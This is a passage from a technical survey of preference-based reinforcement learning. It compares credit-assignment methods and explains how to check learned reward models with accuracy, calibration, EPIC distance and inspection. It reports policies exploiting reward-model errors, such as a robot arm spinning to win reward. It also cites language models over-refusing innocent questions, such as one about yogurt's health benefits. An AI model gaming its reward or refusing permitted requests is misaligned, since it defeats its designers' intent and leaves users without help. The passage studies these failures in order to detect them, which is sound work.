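| P-IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 500 labels, PAWS outscored Preference Transformer by almost 5 points, more than the variation between runs would explain. With 50 labels, its lead was 1.5 points or less, which could be due to chance. No method benefited much from 50 labels. Contrastive Preference Learning and Inverse Preference Learning did slightly worse than behaviour cloning, and the transformer version of PAWS did worse than behaviour cloning on three of the ten tasks.

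The averages also hide differences between tasks. With 500 labels, Contrastive Preference Learning did best at opening a drawer (79%, against 75% for the better version of PAWS) and at pressing a button (87% against 84%). On four walking and running tasks, the better version of PAWS had the highest average return with both label budgets, but sometimes by a small margin. For example, with 500 labels on the four-legged robot, it scored 882 and P-IQL scored 847.

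All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers evaluated each policy repeatedly during training, averaged neighbouring evaluations and reported the highest average. Someone with only preference labels would not know when to stop training to get that result.

### Using the same advantages one step at a time

In the most useful experiment for credit assignment, the researchers changed only the policy update. They learned the advantages as before, but weighted each step by its own advantage instead of the segment's total.

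| Labels | Simple network, segments | Simple network, steps | Transformer, segments | Transformer, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51% | 40% | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | 78% | 67% | 78% | 63% |

With 50 labels, the step-level versions did worse than behaviour cloning, which ignores the learned credit. With 500 labels, the largest drop was in door opening, where the transformer's success rate fell from 96% to 64%. Only lever pulling showed almost no difference between the two updates.

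Taranovic and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between training on segment totals and updating on single steps. For the simple network, the difference is that errors on single steps can cancel in a segment total but not in a step-level update. Its inputs don't change, because it scores each step separately during both training and use.

Preference Transformer and P-IQL both pass single-step rewards to a learning algorithm that estimates long-term values, and they reached 73.5% and 70.7%. The experiment therefore does not show that step rewards are useless. Estimating long-term values may average out some of the errors, whereas the step-level version of PAWS has no value estimates and copies whichever actions have high scores.

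A second test shows that credit becomes less reliable at finer resolution. The researchers trained one transformer on 500 labeled pairs of 64-step segments, then used it to update the policy on segments of the same length or shorter. Average success was 78.2% with 64 steps, 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

A third test also varied the segment length used for the labels. With segments of one step, the two kinds of update are identical. As the segments got longer, step-level updates quickly got worse, with most of the decline by a length of about 16, while segment-level updates stayed much more stable. Longer segments came with fewer labels (10,000 pairs at 64 steps and 20,000 at 32), which may explain some of the decline but can't explain the gap between the two updates at the same length.

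Other algorithms can do worse with longer segments. The one in *SP3O* has no reward or advantage model and instead uses several judgements of each pair. If 73% of them favour one segment, inverting the logistic curve gives that segment a lead of about 1. To estimate how a change of policy would affect performance, the algorithm divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies the lead by all of these ratios. In a long segment, 64 ratios of 1.02 multiply to about 3.6, so a small change in the policy can change the estimate greatly. The algorithm also assumes that people judge what is likely to happen after the segment ends, and when the segment is very short, their judgement depends mostly on that guess. A small experiment confirmed that segments can be too short or too long.

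### Agreement with the expert about single steps

Success rates don't measure whether a policy has identified the right steps, so Taranovic and colleagues took 1,000 segments per task and ranked the steps by how likely the expert was to take the recorded action. They then ranked the steps in the same way for each trained policy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

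The average correlation was 0.22 after segment-level updates and 0.05 after step-level updates. Segment-level updates led to better rankings of single steps even though they give every step in a segment the same weight. This is probably because, as with equal-weight reward models, steps recur in different combinations, so good actions appear more often in good segments.

Still, 0.22 is a weak correlation, so a policy can evidently succeed 78% of the time even when its estimates of which steps were best only slightly match the expert's. In lever pulling, both correlations were negative, and the segment-level one was worse (−0.26 against −0.10).

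### Ten human labellers

Ten people who did not write the paper each compared 50 pairs of robot videos for two tasks. They had to pick a winner in every pair. Each training run used one person's labels, so the averages include differences between people.

| Method | Press button | Open door |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| P-IQL | 53.2% | 64.0% |
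| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |

On the door task, the simple version of PAWS significantly outperformed every other method except Preference Transformer after a strict correction for the number of tests. Under a more lenient correction, its lead over Preference Transformer was also significant. On the button task, PAWS significantly outperformed only behaviour cloning, and only under the lenient correction.

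These results make it less likely that PAWS works only with computed labels. But the two tasks were an easy test of human judgement, because they were short, success was visible, and nobody had to choose between a careful robot and a smooth one.

### Conditions that favoured PAWS

The synthetic labels were generated from an expert's advantages, so they fit PAWS's assumption that people judge by regret. Preference Transformer and Inverse Preference Learning assume that people judge by rewards, which put them at a disadvantage. This mismatch can't fully explain the results, because Contrastive Preference Learning also assumes regret and still did worse than Preference Transformer. The labels were also much less noisy than a person's would be.

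The composition of the segments matters more. Each segment came from a single policy, so it tended to be good or bad throughout, and copying a good segment whole reproduces few bad steps. Taranovic and colleagues argue that such consistent quality is realistic, for example when operators of differing skill control a robot remotely. They acknowledge that single-step weights would probably work better if quality varied from one action to the next, as it does in datasets that add random noise to an expert's actions. Hejna and colleagues tested Contrastive Preference Learning on data of that kind, so each method has done well on data that suit it.

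PAWS is a poor choice for data like the drawer runs, since each run contains one good step and one bad one. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest learning separate weights within each segment in future work. That would bring back the credit assignment problem that PAWS avoids.

The choice of settings may also have helped PAWS. The other methods ran with recommended settings, while PAWS used an effective sample size of 10% of the data, the best of six values in a 500-label test on three of the same ten tasks. With 50 labels, a larger value worked better, so PAWS could have done better there. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more even comparison. It gives most of the older methods the same number of labels as the new one and includes a search for good settings within the recommended ranges.

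The comparison leaves out the two hindsight methods. Hindsight PRIOR needs the robot to keep practising, and Hindsight Preference Learning needs a large set of unlabelled runs. DPPO is also designed to use unlabelled runs, but it was tested without them. With 500 labels, it succeeded 9% of the time at sweeping and 1% at inserting a peg, far below behaviour cloning. These results reflect the missing data, so they don't show how well DPPO performs under its intended conditions.

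### Comparing what happens from each step onwards

PAWS does not divide credit within a segment. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, instead collects so many comparisons that the labels provide credit for each step.

The learner starts eight runs from the same state. At a given step, a judge compares every pair of runs that are still going, looking only at what happens from that step onwards. Each run's action at that step gets +1 for each win, −1 for each loss and 0 for each tie, and its advantage is the average of these scores. An action whose run beats five others and loses to two gets (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43. The policy then trains on these advantages without a reward model.

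However, the runs may be in different states by the time they are compared, so a run might win because it was already ahead and not because of its latest action. A second version therefore trains a critic network to predict the winner from the two states alone, and subtracts that prediction from the result. If the critic's predictions averaged 0.3, the action above would get only 0.13.

Yu compared both versions with a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Another method compares whole trajectories and gives every step the same credit. The table shows the average final return over ten training runs and how often the reward model's predictions matched the comparisons.

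| Task | Step comparisons | With critic | Reward model | Whole runs | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 1,310 | 99% |
| One-legged hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 2,564 | 100% |
| Lunar lander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 102 | 70% |
| Swinging arm | −128 | −86 | −208 | −126 | 80% |

The reward model did significantly worse than step comparisons only on the lunar lander, where its accuracy was also lowest. Yu suggests checking this accuracy before relying on a reward model. The two methods seem about equally good when a sum of step rewards can explain the comparisons. Otherwise, the reward model distorts the judge's comparisons.

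Another of Yu's experiments supports the warning from PAWS about learned credit. A network learned to score actions from the comparisons and was the only source of the advantages. The runner improved faster than with any other version for about 1.2 million steps, then got steadily worse and finished at 798, because the policy had found actions that the network scored too highly. The network's accuracy at comparing states stayed at about 67% throughout, so this check did not reveal the problem.

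In a separate test with five training runs per task, whole-run credit did worse than step-level credit on two of five tasks. The return was −39 compared with 1,094 on the two-legged runner, and 151 compared with 262 on the lunar lander. The other three tasks showed no clear difference. In Yu's method the judge supplies a fresh comparison at each step, while in PAWS a network has to infer step-level credit from labels that each cover 64 steps. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Step-level credit seems to help when it is measured directly, but to hurt when a network has to infer it from too little data.

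The method needs a very large number of labels. Eight runs make 28 pairs at each step, so two million steps of experience across the eight runs could require up to seven million comparisons. Comparing all pairs at only every tenth step preserved the performance of the version without a critic, but that could still require up to 700,000 comparisons, more than a person could provide. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from the same state.

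In the main experiments, a program computed the labels from the true returns. Yu also tried using a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to judge the comparisons for a lander that had to finish on the left half of its pad. In the first attempt, every run crashed because the written descriptions left out the lander's speed, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact. With better descriptions, the lander finished on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, but it touched down successfully in only 27% of all episodes, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. The judge did no better than chance on pairs of similarly bad crashes, which make up most of the comparisons early in training.

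A judge that only names winners can also lead the learner to take bad risks. Suppose one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the rest of the time. The second loses 1.1 on average, but it wins 90% of comparisons. In a simple test of this kind, the learner ended up favouring the action with the lower average in all 20 training runs.

### Preference rewards against subgoals

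Long tasks are harder for every method that has to infer credit. In *VaDar*, Saxena and colleagues compare preference rewards with value disaggregation, which doesn't use preferences but needs a list of subgoals and a way to check them. For soaking a pan, the subgoals are to lift the pan, put it in the sink, lift a sponge, put the sponge in the pan and turn on the water.

The learner estimates a separate long-term value for each subgoal. The policy then maximises the sum of the values for later subgoals, usually leaving out the current one. A policy trained only on the current subgoal may drop the pan where the sponge won't fit.

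The researchers learned the preference rewards by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to complete runs, with labels that ranked successful runs above failed ones. The reward model started with about 500 runs of mixed quality and could receive up to 10,000 more comparisons during training. The researchers had also tried richer labels, but those based on a hand-written reward favoured longer runs, and those based on an expert's value estimates were unreliable for behaviour unlike the expert's.

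Value disaggregation did better overall, with the largest gains on kitchen tasks of up to 1,200 steps, and was the only method that learned to load a dishwasher reliably. But the comparison is uneven, because a program supplied this learner with the robot's completed subgoals at every step, while the preference learner received only whether each run had succeeded. Two failed runs therefore get no useful label for the preference learner, even if one robot nearly finished and the other never lifted the pan.

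Saxena and colleagues addressed this by learning a separate preference reward for each subgoal and summing them. This method still did worse than value disaggregation on all four tasks they tried. On two of them, the robot never improved on the imitation policy it started from. The researchers suspect that small errors in the learned rewards build up over a long task.

Another of their experiments points to a different cause. They added up exact subgoal rewards from the simulator and trained an ordinary value estimate on the total, which also failed on the harder kitchen tasks even though the rewards had no errors from preference learning. Much of the problem may therefore come from combining the subgoals into one number before estimating values. The study gives a good reason to use subgoals when a program can check them, but it provides little evidence about how accurately preferences assign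 credit.

### Choosing a model

A large set of unlabelled runs changes which methods are worth trying. *Hindsight Preference Learning* uses such runs to estimate what usually follows each action. The method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* goes further by learning most of what it needs from them before using any labels. It learns two lists of a few hundred numbers for each state-action pair. One describes the pair itself, and the other predicts which pairs the robot will visit later. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the first list, the method can compute long-term values for any choice of weights without further reinforcement learning.

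The labels then only have to determine one vector of a few hundred numbers. While the two lists are fixed, this fitting problem has no false optima where the search could get stuck. The approach resembles Bayesian REX but keeps a single estimate instead of a posterior. A further stage adjusts the features to fit the preferences. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for fixed datasets, often with far fewer labels. The method avoids an ordinary reward model because, on a simulated walking robot, rewards from a Bradley-Terry model bunched together in the middle of the range, and policies based on them did much worse than policies based on the true rewards.

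None of these comparisons includes a Bayesian model of state-action rewards. Novoseller and colleagues compared several such models with each other, but only on small tasks, where the choice made little difference. The table below therefore combines results from separate experiments. It can suggest which model to try first, but not how much better that model will be.

| Conditions | What to try first | Evidence |
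|---|---|---|
| At most a few hundred state-action pairs, and each run is costly | Dueling posterior sampling with a Bayesian reward model | One study with simulated judges |
| Large state space, further practice possible, hundreds or thousands of labels | Ensemble of neural reward models, with relabelling as in PEBBLE | Several studies, mostly with synthetic labels |
| Fixed dataset, about 500 labels, segments good or bad throughout | PAWS | One study |
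| Fixed dataset, about 50 labels | PAWS or Preference Transformer, checked against behaviour cloning | One study, with small differences |
| Fixed dataset, segments that mix good and bad steps | A method with separate credit for each step, such as Contrastive Preference Learning | An expectation in *PAWS*, with no direct comparison there |
| Fixed dataset and one good demonstration | Search-based preference weighting | One study |
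| Few labels and many unlabelled runs | Hindsight Preference Learning, or the pre-trained features in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | One study for each |
| Large state space and a need for uncertainty estimates | Bayesian REX, or an ensemble if the features must keep changing | Atari tests for Bayesian REX; the direct comparison in *RewardUQ* covers only scores for whole answers |
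| Simulator that can restart from any chosen state, and a cheap automatic judge | Step comparisons without a reward model | One study, by Yu |
| Very long task with subgoals that a program can check | Value disaggregation instead of preferences | One study, *VaDar* |

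## Checking a learned reward model

A reward model can predict every preference correctly and still credit the wrong steps. Suppose two policies supplied all the clips of the drawer task. One swings the arm wide of the cup and withdraws it slowly at the end. The other reaches straight, knocks the cup over and withdraws quickly. The table gives two scores for a five-step clip from each policy, one using the person's real rewards and one using the rewards of a model that penalizes the wrong step.

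| Step | Careful clip | Real | Model | Hasty clip | Real | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Wide | 0 | 0 | Straight, cup falls | −2 | 0 |
| Grip | Grips | 1 | 1 | Grips | 1 | 1 |
| Pull | Slides | 2 | 2 | Slides | 2 | 2 |
| Let go | Lets go | 0 | 0 | Lets go | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw | Slowly | 0 | 0 | Quickly | 0 | −2 |
| Return | | 3 | 3 | | 1 | 1 |

Both sets of rewards predict that the person will prefer the careful clip 88% of the time. New clips from the same two policies would not reveal the error, because the cup falls in exactly the clips that end with a quick withdrawal. Labels always leave some freedom in how to divide the credit. Much of that freedom is harmless, but this error may lead a robot trained on the model's rewards to knock the cup over and then withdraw slowly. The model gives such a run a return of 3, while the person would give it 1.

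The next table lists the usual checks in the order a practitioner would run them, with this model's result on each. Two of them need the true rewards, so they can be run in a simulator with a known reward function but not in deployment.

| Check | Needs true rewards? | Result for the model above |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete clips | No | No error visible |
| Accuracy on clips of the reach alone | No | Predicts 50%, but the person prefers the wide reach 88% of the time |
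| Calibration on complete clips | No | No error visible |
| Correlation with the true step rewards | Yes | 0.68 over the ten steps |
| Distance between reward functions (EPIC) | Yes | Above zero |
| Inspection of the lowest-scored steps | No | Includes the quick withdrawal but not the falling cup |
| Human judgement of a trained policy | No | The robot may knock the cup over |

### Accuracy and calibration

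Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the model gives the higher return to the clip the person preferred. The new pairs should come from new trajectories, since the model may have memorized how good the training trajectories were. *Event2Reward* (2026) tests its model on 433 pairs made from 46 successful and 93 failed robot runs, none of which were used for training or validation. Each run appears in about six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The paper therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole runs.

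Accuracy on long clips is weak evidence of accuracy on short ones. In *PAWS*, a model trained on 64-step segments became less useful as the segments used to update the policy got shorter. A practitioner can collect extra labels on shorter clips, down to the shortest that people can judge, and see at what length accuracy starts to fall.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between tasks. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three general-purpose reward models for robots with human judgements of real robot videos. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. The models ordered 72% to 77% correctly when the robot had to pick up and place an object, but only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool.

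The test pairs should also resemble what the policy will produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a language model's reward model scores only the current policy's answers during training, so its accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found in experiments that reward models with higher accuracy on a general benchmark tended to produce worse language models. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted the language model's quality much better.

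Some researchers report the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). It is a rank correlation between the person's preferences and those the rewards imply. Without ties, it equals the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs compared, so an accuracy of 90% gives a coefficient of 0.8. The coefficient gives no more information about single steps than accuracy does.

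The coefficient can still help people who write rewards by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Landers trained on the final rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient after every change, and 20% of the time for the other five. The coefficient also needs enough data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), it predicted preferences between trained agents clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons.

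Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often people actually choose each clip. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\bar p_m - f_m\right|$$

Here *n*ₘ of the *n* predictions fall in bin *m*, *p̄*ₘ is their average, and *f*ₘ is how often the predicted choice occurred. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, because an 88% prediction for one clip is also a 12% prediction for the other.

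Checking calibration can reveal errors of scale that accuracy misses. Tripling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but raises a predicted preference probability from 88% to 99.8%. This overconfidence matters most when the learner uses its uncertainty to choose new pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps a posterior over a small set of directions in which the network's weights can vary, and updates it after each label. In simulated control tasks, the resulting model was at least as well calibrated as four common alternatives.

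### Comparing the rewards with the true ones

In a small test environment, a researcher can plot the learned reward against the true one for every state-action pair. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for two tasks. The match was almost perfect on a road network, where the true rewards were weighted sums of known features. It was looser in the other task, where the rewards followed rules that depended on context.

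In larger environments, the usual measure is the correlation between learned and true rewards over a sample of steps. Adikari and colleagues recommend also checking how the model ranks whole policies, because the two results can disagree. On a hopping robot, their method had a rank correlation with the true rewards of 0.945 over single steps and 0.914 over policies. A rival method did much worse over steps, at 0.648, but slightly better over policies, at 0.933.

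A plain correlation also penalises harmless shaping, such as moving a point of reward from the grip to the reach before it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to ignore such shaping. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

$$R_{\text{std}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

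The reward may now also depend on the next state *s*′, and γ is the discount factor. *m*(*x*) is the average reward for leaving a state *x* when the action and next state are drawn independently at random, and *m̄* is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. Shaping that adds a bonus for arriving in *s*′ also lowers the average reward for leaving *s*′, so the term γ*m*(*s*′) cancels the bonus. The other two terms cancel the potential of the starting state and any constant.

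EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze. A reward function learned from preferences had an EPIC distance of 0.06 to 0.10 from the true one, depending on the coverage distribution. A policy trained on it earned a return of −5.6, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Two reward functions learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 to 0.93, and policies trained on them earned −27 and −31.

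They also proved that a small distance limits how much return is lost by training on the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With γ at 0.99, rewards of 1 or −1 and ideal coverage, returns can range from −100 to 100, and a distance of 0.05 still allows a loss of 80.

The distance can miss errors in states that are rarely visited by the behaviour it is measured on. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one everywhere except near a remote spot behind a wall, where it gave more reward than at the real goal. The distance was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's behaviour and 0.017 on random behaviour, but a policy trained on this reward function scored −30 under the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.40, only when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which reached the far side of the wall.

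A comparison that is too broad can also mislead. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance of this type cannot guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The proof takes a reward function and its exact opposite, then adds to both the same large component, which never affects any policy's return. This makes the distance between them small, although they still favour opposite behaviour. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a distance that uses knowledge of how actions change the state, which avoids scoring transitions far outside the reward model's training data. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, so larger environments require an approximation from samples.

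Without true rewards, EPIC can only compare learned models with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be right. Agreement is weak evidence if the models were all trained on the same clips, since they could all have mistakenly assigned low reward to the quick withdrawal.

### Looking at steps and policies

Inspection needs only a person who knows the task. They sort the steps of some new runs by predicted reward and watch the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked steps. If a serious mistake in those runs is not at the bottom of the list, that suggests a problem with the reward model.

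Tian and colleagues plotted the reward for each video frame and found cases where it rose despite a mistake. In one task, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the rewards from all three models rose throughout. When another robot poured nuts and some missed the plate, the rewards from two of the models kept rising. Value-order correlation, a common automatic check, measures whether predicted values rise with time in videos of experts. It needs no true rewards, but a model can score well on it and still miss collisions and spills.

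The last check is to train a policy and have people compare its behaviour with another policy's, without knowing which is which. If the policy is bad, either the reward model or the reinforcement learning could be at fault. A good demonstration helps to show which. If the model gives the bad policy a higher return than the demonstration, the reward model is wrong. If it gives the policy a lower return, the reinforcement learning has failed to find behaviour that the model scores more highly.

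A good policy does not prove that the rewards are right either. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward model ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so testing its policy does not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state.

### Credit for the wrong feature

The quick withdrawal is an example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion".

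In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced reward misidentification in three simulated tasks, even with 52,326 labelled pairs per task and no labelling errors. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| | Reaching a target | Feeding a patient | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
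| Accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Predicted return, policy from learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted return, policy from true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success, policy from learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, policy from true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the worse policy higher in every task, so the reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Good runs in the training data were slightly faster, and spinning took this weak correlation to an extreme. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Most training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

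These errors are visible in saliency maps, which show how the predicted reward changes with each input. For the reaching arm, the map showed a reward for speed, which the true reward function did not contain.

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant input, the spoon's position. Hiding the food from the reward model cut feeding success from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.

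When the simulated judge made random errors, the policies got much worse but accuracy on the test pairs did not fall. When EPIC was computed on the reward model's own training data, the rewards learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further away when it was computed on the states that the trained policies visited.

One remedy is to ask people why they prefer a clip. Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, which adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns the clip into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

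$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi\cdot\psi}{\psi\cdot\psi}\,\psi, \qquad \varphi_{\perp} = \varphi - \varphi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the clip's reward, but training fits the preference labels using only the contribution from φ∥. The stricter of two versions also pushes the contribution from φ⊥ to be equal for both clips, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice.

In one test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When the colours were swapped, a model trained without reasons for the preferences chose the right clip 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the stricter version of ReCouPLe, which uses reasons. With reasons on only a quarter of the labels, accuracy was still 78%. In another test, the background colour of the images always matched the label during training. When the background colours were swapped,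 the model without reasons scored 37% on a pushing task, worse than guessing, and the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 79%.

Part of this success probably comes from training on several tasks at once. The larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, but the reason stayed the same. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network could still learn to represent redness along the direction for "larger". A program supplied the reasons, and they were always relevant, whereas people may give vague or mistaken ones.

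In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. People also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the network learned to predict these along with the preference. For comparison, the researchers tried penalizing rewards that were large or changed sharply from one step to the next. They added each learned reward to a hand-written one, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and three people compared the resulting policies blind.

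| Reward model trained on | Success (0.1) | Preferred by judges (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred by judges (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The labellers' reasons helped, but the penalty alone did about as well or better and requires no extra work from them. The penalty could do harm when one step is much worse than the rest. For example, it would spread the blame for a fallen cup over the neighbouring steps.

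### Joining fragments that do not fit together

Step rewards let a learner combine the best parts of different runs, but overestimating the reward for even one step can make a bad combination look good. The risk is greater for an offline learner, which works from a fixed dataset and cannot test the combination.

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The dataset contains the runs 1–3–5, 1–4–6 and 2–4–5, and the best route from state 1 is 1–3–5. But the reward model gives the move from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of 2, so the learner joins the start of 1–4–6 to the end of 2–4–5 and follows 1–4–5, a route that isn't in the dataset. A warning sign of this problem is a policy that has a higher predicted return than any recorded run but looks worse to people watching it.

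Their remedy keeps the policy close to complete runs with high predicted returns. The policy is a decision transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded actions given the return still to come. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} - \lambda\sum_t Q(s_t,\hat a_t)$$

where *â*ₜ is the policy's own action and *Q* is its estimated long-term value. The weight λ starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy first learns to reproduce good runs and only later tries to improve on them by combining parts.

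Like Christiano and colleagues, Tu and colleagues average the separately normalised rewards of several models. This makes the differences between steps clearer without exaggerating errors as much as normalising the average does.

The method averaged 82.9 on nine walking, running and hopping datasets labelled by crowdworkers, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. Its score fell to 79.6 with λ held constant and to 80.3 without the normalisation. On six datasets for a simulated hand, the method scored 49.1, compared with 38.1 for a standard learner using preference-based rewards.

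Never combining runs is too cautious. A decision transformer without the *Q* term averaged 67.5 on the nine datasets, while the standard learner averaged 73.3. The results support limiting how freely a learner combines runs, but they do not show that its step rewards have become more accurate.

### Exploiting errors outside the data

A policy that can explore may find behaviour that nobody compared but that the reward model happens to score highly. The spinning arm's predicted return, for example, was 13 times that of the policy trained on the true reward. A predicted return far above anything in the labelled data is a reason to watch what the policy does before trusting it.

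A second reward model, not used in training, can help reveal errors in the first. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained language models to be both helpful and harmless. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while the held-out one scored them negatively. The problem did not appear on a dataset of harmful requests, where refusing is correct. This check needs no true rewards, but it misses errors that both reward models share.

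It is hard to fix this problem by keeping the policy near the training data. Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for visiting unfamiliar states, which they detected with another network. Performance got even worse, because the policy could also exploit that network's errors.

More varied data addresses the cause directly. Tian and colleagues argue that robot reward models give scores that are too high because they learn mostly from successful runs. When the researchers gave one of the models videos of real failures before it scored new runs, its scores agreed better with people's preferences. In the drawer task, the most useful addition would be a clip of the robot knocking the cup over and then withdrawing slowly.
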